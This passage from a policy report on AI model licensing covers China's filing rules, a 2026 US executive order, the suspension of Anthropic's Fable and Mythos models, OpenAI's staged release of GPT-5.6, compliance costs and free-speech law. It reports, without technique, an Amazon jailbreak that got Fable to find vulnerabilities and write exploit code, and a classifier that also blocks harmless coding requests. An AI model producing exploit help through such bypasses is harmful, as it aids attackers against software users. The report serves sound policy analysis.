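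The Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer doesn't need a filing to train a model of any size, let its own staff use it, or sell it abroad. It can apparently also publish the model's parameters without one, since offering a download is not the same as running a service. The filing system therefore doesn't cover most of the dangers that worry supporters of model licences.

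Many products also reach users without following the rules. In July 2026 the CAC announced that it had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of an enforcement campaign, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. The figure probably covers many kinds of violation besides missing filings. Still, it is far larger than the number of filed services, so the CAC evidently can't rely only on checks before launch.

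In 2026, China's CAC published seven filings for generative AI that runs on phones, where the provider may have less control after release than it has over a chatbot on its own computers. Rules on services that imitate human interaction, such as companion chatbots, took effect that July. They require security measures from launch until the service closes, and forbid providers from passing users' conversations to third parties, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). China therefore now combines its model checks with more rules that depend on how people use the product.

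### Mythos and the executive order of 2 June

The American arrangement began with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model could find thousands of previously unknown software flaws by itself, according to CNBC reporting summarised by Claw Times. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, for use in cyber defence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks to discuss the model.

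On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gives agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The definition is not based on training compute, biological weapons or loss of control.

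The order also directs agencies to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A developer could ask whether its model is covered, and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The order doesn't specify what happens if the government objects to what it finds. It includes no grounds for refusal and doesn't require developers to wait for a decision.

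Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only what that section of the order authorises, so it doesn't affect the government's powers under other laws. Under another clause, the order creates no enforceable rights, so a developer probably couldn't rely on section 3(c) in court.

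### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Anthropic released two versions of its next model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for trusted partners in cyber defence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

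Fable had already gone through voluntary testing. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and other testers had spent thousands of hours trying to get past its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None had found a "universal jailbreak", a trick that unlocks a wide range of hacking help.

On 11 June Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, warned the White House that people could bypass the safeguards. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was answering a request for feedback, according to a person familiar with its discussions. Officials then spent 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, Politico, 2026).

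Anthropic kept the model online. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including people in the United States and its own staff. It had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government's reasons emerged gradually. Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger. On 14 June a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the flaw, Lawrence (2026) reported for Fox Business in *Trump admin says Anthropic's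 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The letter became public only when Bloomberg published it on 16 June, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?* in the Harvard Law Review.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes such assessments. He also confirmed that the letter had not gone through the multi-department review that an ordinary export licence requires.

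Anthropic disputes that the flaw justified a shutdown. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the test, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. The company has an interest in this result, but the government has not published evidence against it.

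The controls ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

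In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's testers were satisfied with the safeguards Fable had when Lutnick sent his letter.

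### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the government what the model could do since before the letter to Anthropic, and that Sam Altman discussed the launch with Lutnick on 24 June.

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the government had to clear each customer first. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that about 20 organisations got access and that OpenAI didn't name them. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI accepted this as a short-term step but objected to it becoming the "long-term default", because it kept the model from users and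 cyber defenders who needed it.

CAISI carried out further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light (*Scoop*, 2026). The public launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but didn't describe them (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*, 2026). He said government testing is good as long as it is "understandable, fair and quick".

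OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra models did far better than GPT-5.6 in AISI's Zero Energy simulation, so judged by hacking ability, they deserved such a review too.

### The framework completed in August

The administration finished its voluntary framework around the start of August and discussed it with AI executives on 4 August, but did not publish it. According to people familiar with the framework who spoke to the Wall Street Journal (Ramkumar 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*), it applies to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. Their makers "would have to voluntarily submit" them for testing before release, which leaves unclear whether they could refuse.

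The definition of "state of the art" is apparently loose enough that developers and officials could disagree about it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would probably have to take part, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not.

Open-weight models from American companies are exempt. The administration wants to avoid slowing innovation, and these models may be less capable than the best closed ones. On safety grounds, however, open-weight models need approval more than closed ones do, because a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model the way Anthropic withdrew Fable.

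In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra shortly before its launch in November, so at least one developer could still share an unreleased model with Britain. The secrecy also makes it hard to know which releases since GPT-5.6 have gone through the American review.

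The table compares the two systems using the four questions from the start of the report.

| Question | China's filing | The US arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rule? | A public generative AI service that could influence opinion | A closed American model with leading hacking abilities |
| What comes under examination? | The training data and the model's answers | The model's hacking abilities and its safeguards |
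| At which stage? | Before public launch in China | Before release, though the government acted against Fable after release |
| Who decides? | The CAC and its local offices | Officially the developer, but officials decided when Fable could return and pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 |

### Whether the American scheme is licensing

Adam Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the United States now has a licensing system in all but name. He accepts that no single step created it, but says that together the steps let the administration set the standards for new models, choose who gets early access and decide when the public may use them. In his view, OpenAI's cooperation was only formally voluntary, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

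Some people on the right agree. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025 and co-wrote the proposal to supervise developers, had predicted that the order would create an involuntary approval system. After the limits on GPT-5.6, he concluded in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that his prediction had come true.

When Axios reported the green light for GPT-5.6, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official described the meetings and tests as voluntary and cited the order's clause on licensing.

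The official describes the order itself correctly, but Kessler's testimony suggests that companies are not really free to decline, because they can expect a penalty if they do. When a congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's procedure.

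The two episodes also differ. For nearly three weeks, Anthropic needed a licence, though only for foreign users and only after it had released the models. OpenAI received only a request, and no published rule required it to wait for approval. Nobody knows whether Lutnick would have sent it a similar letter if it had refused.

"De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes how the government treated the most capable closed models in June and July. The term is too broad for American AI in general, since most developers and all American open-weight models appear to be outside the scheme. In legal form, the arrangement is closest to a power to block combined with early access to the model. The best test would be a covered company releasing a model without review. If the government did nothing in response, the scheme would look voluntary.

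### Speed, feasibility and leverage

The American cases show that a government can examine a frontier model without delaying its release for long. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its preview, compared with an average of two months in Beijing. But the 13 days don't include the talks before the preview, and senior officials dealt with only two companies. An office that had to handle every frontier model would probably take longer, unless it had far more staff than CAISI needed in June.

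Officials could also do more than approve or refuse a model. Letting about 20 organisations use GPT-5.6 first gave the government time to test it while some customers benefited. The limited return of Mythos 5 worked similarly. A licensing law could make such stages a normal condition of release.

The Fable episode gives less reason for confidence in tests before release. Government testers had examined the safeguards, yet Amazon raised a new concern two days after the launch. If CAISI thought as highly of the original safeguards as Anthropic reports, a licensing authority would probably have approved Fable and then had to decide whether to revoke the licence. Any approval system would need a way to handle new findings without treating each one as an emergency.

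The government had considerable leverage over Anthropic. It could threaten the company with criminal charges, as PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reported. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and Bove notes that the risk of another sudden shutdown could have spoiled those plans. By the end of June, the company had promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing, and a large amount of computing power for research.

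This leverage doesn't reach every developer. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, was among the models that reproduced the results in the Amazon report. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the ban was hard to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere.

The episodes don't show whether the intervention made anyone safer. If Anthropic's tests are right, the shutdown was a false alarm. The changes to GPT-5.6 may have been more valuable, but outsiders can't judge them because neither side has described them.

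### Deciding without published rules

Some of the trouble in June came from how the government made its decisions, and a better law could have avoided it. The clearest problem was the lack of a standard. Anthropic didn't know how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would act, and it warned that applying the standard used for Fable to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how much skill an attack still needs, and how easily someone could find the technique. The Amazon technique would probably have scored low on the first criterion, since weaker models could produce the same results. An authority shouldn't simply adopt a scale written by the companies it supervises, but with even a rough published scale, officials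 would have had to compare Fable with models already available.

The second problem was the lack of a procedure. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had to negotiate with the department that had issued it. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. A statute could have required the government to hold a hearing soon after the order and explain the evidence, as some of the bills in Congress would. Anthropic supports giving the government the power to block unsafe models, provided the process is statutory and transparent.

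Broad discretion also makes it hard to tell a safety decision from a political one. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Nothing published proves that this dispute influenced Lutnick, but Conner worries that nobody could easily find out if it had. He gives the example of an administration that secretly approves its own party as a "trusted partner" before an election, but not the other party. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply equally to all.

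The National Security Agency has good reasons to keep its exact tests secret. If it published them, developers could train their models to do well on them, and hackers might learn from the material. But the government could still publish which models need review, how long a review may take, the grounds for holding a model back and a summary of each decision. China, for example, publishes the pass marks for its tests but not every question. Openness has limits, however, because a company in China can know exactly what the authorities require and still have to censor its model to comply.

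## Costs, competition, and models beyond the licence's reach

Rules on uses spread their costs over thousands of companies that build or buy AI products, while rules on the most capable models put them on a handful of developers, which could easily pay for the testing. Two other objections to a model licence are harder to answer: that it may shut out new competitors, and that it can't reach models that foreign companies publish for anyone to download.

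### What compliance costs and who pays

Nobody has measured what the AI Act's high-risk rules cost, because they don't apply until December 2027. The Commission originally estimated that a company would pay at most €10,000, according to a March 2026 briefing from the European Parliament's research service. CEPS, the think tank that led the Commission's cost study, estimated in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that one requirement alone, a quality management system, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain.

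The Commission's staff left out the cost of a quality management system because most companies that make AI systems already have one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). That is probably true of a medical device maker. A start-up whose only product ranks job applicants may not have one, and would have to recover the cost from that product alone.

For the other requirements, the study estimated an extra cost of 17% for a company that had met none of them before. On a tool that cost €200,000 to develop, that would be €34,000. Another think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, applied the 17% to all spending on AI and concluded that the Act would cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS objected that only about 10% of systems would be high-risk and that most companies already did some of the work. The objection is sound, although the 10% is an assumption.

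In November 2025 the Commission conceded that several of its original estimates could be too low. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, it also proposed letting all small and medium-sized firms use a simplified quality management system that had been open only to the very smallest.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed cost estimate for models. It covers the strict rules the European Parliament wanted in 2023, including internal tests, outside evaluation, documentation and quality management.

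| Training compute (operations) | Investment in the model | Cost of complying | Share of the investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

These figures are probably too low today. The Future Society was campaigning for stricter rules, and it assumed that five extra people would work on each model for three to five months. METR's review of Anthropic's research alone took 11 weeks, and Britain's AI Security Institute needed five months to build a single simulated network. But even at ten times the estimate, compliance for the largest model would cost less than 1% of the investment.

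The estimate excludes the cost of delay, which could be far higher than the cost of testing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or more than $100 million a day, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The company could use its computers for other work during a review. But a model awaiting approval earns little, and a competitor may overtake it within months.

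Rules on use can cost more in total than rules on models. Suppose 500 firms each build a high-risk product on the same model and spend €34,000 on compliance. Their total would be €17 million, about twelve times what The Future Society estimates compliance would cost for the largest model. The companies that use these products would each spend less, mostly on staff time for oversight and record-keeping, but there would be many more of them.

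This doesn't make model rules better value, because testing a model can't replace testing each product. The difference matters more for who can bear the cost. A frontier developer can spread it over millions of customers, while a firm with one product may have only a few clients to spread it over.

### Whether licences protect the companies that hold them

Soon after Sam Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency in May 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for something similar, according to the think tank Brookings. Critics suspected that the leading companies wanted a rule that would keep competitors out. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

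In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published that June, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that licences would leave only a few companies able to build the best models, and that this would make AI more dangerous. If thousands of apps run on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. Employers who use the same hiring tool may all reject the same applicant. Those few companies would also have great influence over what people can discuss with chatbots and the opinions they hear. Licence holders could dismiss their critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology.

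Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that nobody could enforce a licence, because malicious developers would ignore it and training was becoming cheap. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open models, had cost less than $1 million to train, on 384 chips over two months.

These two complaints are in tension, since a licence that nobody can enforce won't keep many competitors out. Both could still be partly true if honest start-ups gave up while criminals and foreign companies carried on without a licence.

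Later that month, Narayanan and Kapoor called for AI companies to publish transparency reports, which would burden newcomers much less. They still oppose licensing in a longer 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, where they treat it as one of several attempts to limit who can obtain powerful models. They would rather make society resilient, for example by better defending the systems that attackers target, so that the spread of a model does less harm.

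Supporters of licences reply that the market is already closed to most companies. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and now spends at a rate of almost $40 billion a year. A start-up that can't afford the computers would be shut out even without a €1.4 million test. A licence threshold of 10²⁶ operations would also exempt most small developers.

The reply is weaker for a low threshold. In The Future Society's own figures, a model at 10²⁶ operations needs about 33 times the investment of one at 10²⁴ but costs less than twice as much to bring into compliance, so compliance takes about 19 times as large a share of the smaller model's investment. Subsidies could fix this part of the problem cheaply, since covering all compliance costs for twenty developers at the lower level would take about €16 million.

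Large companies also have advantages besides money. A newcomer has to learn the procedure while its investors wait, whereas large companies can keep staff in the capital to answer officials' questions, as OpenAI did before it launched GPT-5.6, and their experts may help write the tests.

AI companies are no longer united in supporting licensing, if they ever were. Altman had turned against prior approval by 2025. In 2026, according to Lawfare, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta joined more than 230 other companies and organisations in a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Nvidia has a commercial interest in there being many developers, since it sells chips to all kinds of them.

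### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules

Medical devices offer better evidence on competition than the arguments about AI do, because the FDA has moved some types of device to lighter review but not other, similar types. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) uses reclassifications from 1980 to 2015 to estimate how much approval requirements reduce innovation.

Its method, difference-in-differences, compares how much the reclassified devices changed with how much similar devices changed over the same years. If both groups followed the same trend beforehand, a gap that opens afterwards is probably due to the new rules. Rogers found no sign that the trends differed before the rules changed, and companies could rarely predict when the FDA would act.

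| | From the strictest class to the middle one | From the middle class to the lightest |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Soft contact lenses | Ventilator tubing |
| Innovation | Patent filings and FDA submissions rose by 140–315% | Patent filings rose modestly |
| Companies new to the FDA's device process | Rose by 600% | Rose by 72% |
| Serious adverse events | No significant change | Fell significantly |

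Prices of outpatient procedures that used the devices in the right-hand column also fell by 32%. The largest gains in innovation came from smaller firms with little experience of the FDA, which supports the view that approval favours established companies.

The percentages are large partly because the starting numbers were small. Fiedler, discussing an earlier version of the study in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, noted that the move out of the strictest class added about 2.3 new devices a year, from a base of 0.5. About 30% of them came from new entrants. The results for adverse events after that move were mixed and noisy, so they can't rule out some loss of safety.

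Rogers attributes the safety gains in the lightest class partly to lawsuits. FDA clearance had given manufacturers a legal defence when injured patients sued. Once they lost that defence, large firms had more reason to prevent injuries, while small firms could limit their losses by going bankrupt. Safety improved mainly at the large firms.

These results don't apply directly to frontier models. The FDA relaxed its rules for established devices after years of experience with how they fail. Rogers finds that relaxing rules while people are still discovering the dangers can encourage innovation but also raise risk. Frontier models are at this stage. Liability is also a weak substitute for review if a single accident could cause more damage than the company can pay for.

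The study is more useful as a warning about use licences. It cites a survey of 204 mostly young device companies in which 510(k) clearance, the easier of the FDA's main routes, cost $24 million on average and delayed sales by ten months. Full premarket approval cost $75 million. An AI licence for hiring or credit tools might be much cheaper, since it would rarely need clinical trials. But many of the firms that now sell such tools could not afford even a tenth of the 510(k) cost.

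Approval can also help newcomers, because customers may trust a small company's product more if an authority has examined it. Whether this would work for AI depends on how well the authority can test it. *An FDA for AI?*, a 2024 paper by Carpenter and Ezell, warns that drug-style approval fits frontier models badly, partly because the product is hard to define and nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms.

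### Models that no licence covers

A licensing law binds companies that operate where it applies. A developer abroad can train a model without a licence and publish its parameters, and people in the licensing country can download them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that the developer can't recall the model and that users can remove its safeguards by training it a little further.

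The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading closed models. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put China about six months behind the United States. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which alarmed Washington. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model while evading detection.

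Such copying is done by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Every AI company uses it, often on its own models. Fedasiuk argues that a ban would be unenforceable because any paying customer can turn a model's answers into training data. The United States could still punish large-scale fraud, but this would only slow Chinese developers, not stop them, since they also do serious research of their own. A licensed model may therefore help train an unlicensed one even if nobody steals its parameters.

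How long China's most capable models remain openly available depends partly on its government. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for openness in AI but also for security and control. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government has not decided how to balance the two. If it began to hold back those models, licences elsewhere would reach much further.

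### How much time a licence can buy

In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a licence might "buy a few years of time". That period now looks shorter. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several general benchmarks. The lag could be longer or shorter for a dangerous skill such as breaking into networks.

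Abilities also become cheaper to use. In September 2026 Roodman and Bye reported in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of a given level of performance had been falling 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach a particular score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. Answering 75% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

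The rate of decline varies by field and over time. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold in games. The price of a given level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year in the first months after a model reaches that level, but at less than fivefold a year two years later.

Roodman and Bye measured the price of running models, including closed ones, and not the cost of training them. Their result therefore doesn't show how soon another developer could build a model with the same ability. It does suggest that an ability gets cheaper to use once a model has it. GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network cost $168 in a typical run. If the price of hacking fell as fast as the average in the study, the same attack would cost about $13 a year later, though nobody has shown that it falls that fast.

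Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, concludes from the same data that open models threaten closed frontier models less than it seems, because the closed models are becoming cheaper as well as better. This is a fair point about ordinary customers, but a criminal who wants a model without safeguards or monitoring would still choose an open one, even at a higher price.

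A licence on closed models can give the public a head start, probably of months, before similar abilities are free to download. Software companies could use the restricted model during that time to find and repair flaws in their products, which was the purpose of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The head start helps less where defences take years to improve, as with old equipment in hospitals and power stations. It also shrinks if the licensing office denies defenders access to the model.

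The head start also disappears if a domestic company publishes an equally capable model, so a licence would have to cover open-weight releases. A Tech Policy Press commentary argues that governments shouldn't ban open models but should require their developers to reduce the risks. Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would send universities, start-ups and foreign governments to Chinese models without slowing China. Given both arguments, it makes sense for a licence to hold back an open model only if it is well ahead of anything already published, because there is little to gain from holding back others.

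An American rule from January 2025 applied this idea to closed models. It would have required a licence to export the parameters of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but it exempted any model less powerful than the best open-weight one, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The exemption avoids restricting capabilities that anyone can already download, but it would let a Chinese company loosen American controls by releasing a more powerful open-weight model.

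### Controls on chips and hosting

Governments can influence foreign developers indirectly by controlling access to the chips they need. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with what Chinese companies can use, including what they rent abroad. It estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, and an end to licences for Nvidia's H200 chips, would widen the American lead in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030 the lead could be 5 to 17 times, depending mostly on how many chips China makes itself.

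Enforcement of export controls on chips has been far from strict. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. In November 2026 the United States closed one large gap by restricting Chinese developers' use of American chips in overseas data centres. If that restriction works, it should lengthen the head start that a licence gives, but it won't affect models that people have already downloaded.

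Open-weight models beyond the licence's reach can still be controlled through the companies that run them for others. The largest need expensive hardware, so many customers use them through a hosting service. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls on open models but argues that companies providing access are often best placed to act against misuse. These companies could check who their customers are and close attackers' accounts. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) similarly argues that controls still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

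A licence for hosting would do more to stop casual misuse than to stop a government or a well-funded gang, which can buy its own computers. It would not cover smaller models that run on a home computer. The licence could also burden harmless users. Many American firms rely on Chinese models because they are cheap, and Washington has been debating whether to make companies liable for hosting them.

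### How foreign customers reacted to the June controls

Export controls can also push customers towards models that a licence doesn't cover. When the United States cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed "overreliance on certain models" and said it was never good to have only one option. The research firm Gartner told clients that this was the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, and that it would probably happen again.

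The European Union had already launched a plan to depend less on foreign technology earlier that month, and the controls gave its supporters a good example. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment said that Chinese open models would be an attractive back-up for some purposes. A customer can keep its own copy of such a model, and no government can switch that copy off. But Leicht thought no other country was close enough to the United States in chips and data centres to make Washington reconsider.

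Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the American limits could help Chinese companies sell their models abroad. These statements and forecasts were made within weeks of the shutdown and don't show that many customers switched. A published procedure with advance notice would probably worry foreign customers less than an order that took effect the same evening.

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

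Once the high-risk rules start in December 2027, researchers will be able to replace the cost estimates with real figures. They could record what companies spend on each product before and after that date, separating firms that already had a quality management system from those that had to build one. Model developers could report what their tests cost and how many days each finished model waited for a decision. If waiting cost much more than testing, a legal deadline for the authority's decision would help more than a subsidy.

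An economist could test the charge about incumbents by copying the design of the medical device study. If a country introduced a licence at a fixed threshold, the economist could compare developers just above the threshold with those just below it. If new companies stopped entering the upper group, or many developers kept their models slightly under the threshold, the licence would be discouraging competition. With so few frontier developers, though, a clear pattern might take years to appear.

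The most useful number for a model licence is how long open-weight models take to match a dangerous ability first seen in a closed model. The AI Security Institute could measure this by running each new open model through the same simulated networks. Software companies could then report how many of the flaws found by the closed model they had repaired by the time an open model matched it. If they had repaired nearly all of them, even a six-month delay would be valuable. If most were still unrepaired, a longer delay might help, but so might spending the money on repairs.

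## Whether the law allows a licence to train or publish a model

The US Congress could probably require a licence for the most capable models, but no court has ruled on such a requirement. Free-speech law would limit how the licence works, especially if the licence controlled the publication of a model's parameters. EU law has no equivalent obstacle, although lawmakers there would have to justify the licence as a measure for the European market.

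### Prior restraint and computer code

The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from restricting freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders or permit requirements that block speech before it reaches anyone. A licence requirement always applies before the activity it covers, so if that activity is speech, the government will find the requirement harder to defend in court.

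In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the New York Times from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the disclosure would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country to justify blocking it. One of the few exceptions came in 1979, when a federal judge in Wisconsin barred the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

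People who say that "code is speech" usually have the Bernstein case in mind. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but export rules required a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel in California ruled that the licence requirement was an unlawful prior restraint. The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas and that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion.

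Bernstein's victory is a weak precedent. The court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before they could rule. The panel had also limited its reasoning to source code, which people write and read, and did not address compiled code, which only a machine reads.

Later courts have often accepted that code can be speech but upheld restrictions on it anyway. In 2001 an appeals court in New York upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the program did and not at any idea it expressed. A year earlier the same court had upheld a registration requirement for sellers of software that told customers when to trade currency futures, because the sellers meant customers to follow the instructions mechanically.

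### Whether a model's weights are speech

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that a model's weights (its trained parameters) work mainly as instructions to a machine, whereas people use source code to express ideas to each other. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, about California's SB 1047, adds that nobody writes the weights, and that leading experts needed months even to begin to interpret those of a medium-sized model.

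Michel Paradis took the opposite view in Lawfare in July 2024. He argued that large language models are models of expressive activity, so they have a clear claim to count as "pure speech" themselves. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show a compelling reason for a restriction and keep it narrow. Most laws fail this test. Rozenshtein's side would expect intermediate scrutiny at most, which requires only an important reason unrelated to suppressing ideas and a restriction that fits that reason reasonably well.

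Weights could count as speech even though nobody can read them, since nobody can read the file of a digital film either, and films are protected. A stronger argument against protection is that a film shows what its makers chose to show, while a model produces answers that its developer never thought of and may disagree with. This makes the case for treating weights as speech fairly weak, though not hopeless. Researchers also publish weights so that colleagues can study them, which is closer to what Bernstein was doing.

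### Training, publishing and selling access

**A licence to train** would restrict a computation before the model has produced any output, so it is the easiest of the three to defend. A developer could still object that the law burdens a tool for making speech, and could cite the Supreme Court's 1983 decision to strike down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. But a threshold based on training compute applies regardless of the content the model will produce, so a court would probably use intermediate scrutiny at most. It could use stricter scrutiny if officials began to judge the opinions in the training data.

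**A licence to publish weights** comes closest to the Bernstein case, because a developer without one could not release the weights to the public. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of a court striking down the requirement by exempting the training code and the research paper, which people do read and which have a much stronger claim to protection as speech.

**A licence to sell access** through a chatbot or programming interface leaves the weights on the developer's computers, so the dispute is about the model's answers and the user's right to receive them. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025) that a model has no intentions, so its output is not speech and users have no right to receive it. TechFreedom argues the opposite in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), relying on the public's right to information and the developer's right to editorial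 control. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, was not prepared at that early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

The second half of Atkinson and colleagues' argument seems doubtful, because in 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad. A listener's right therefore does not depend entirely on the speaker's, although the propaganda in that case had human authors.

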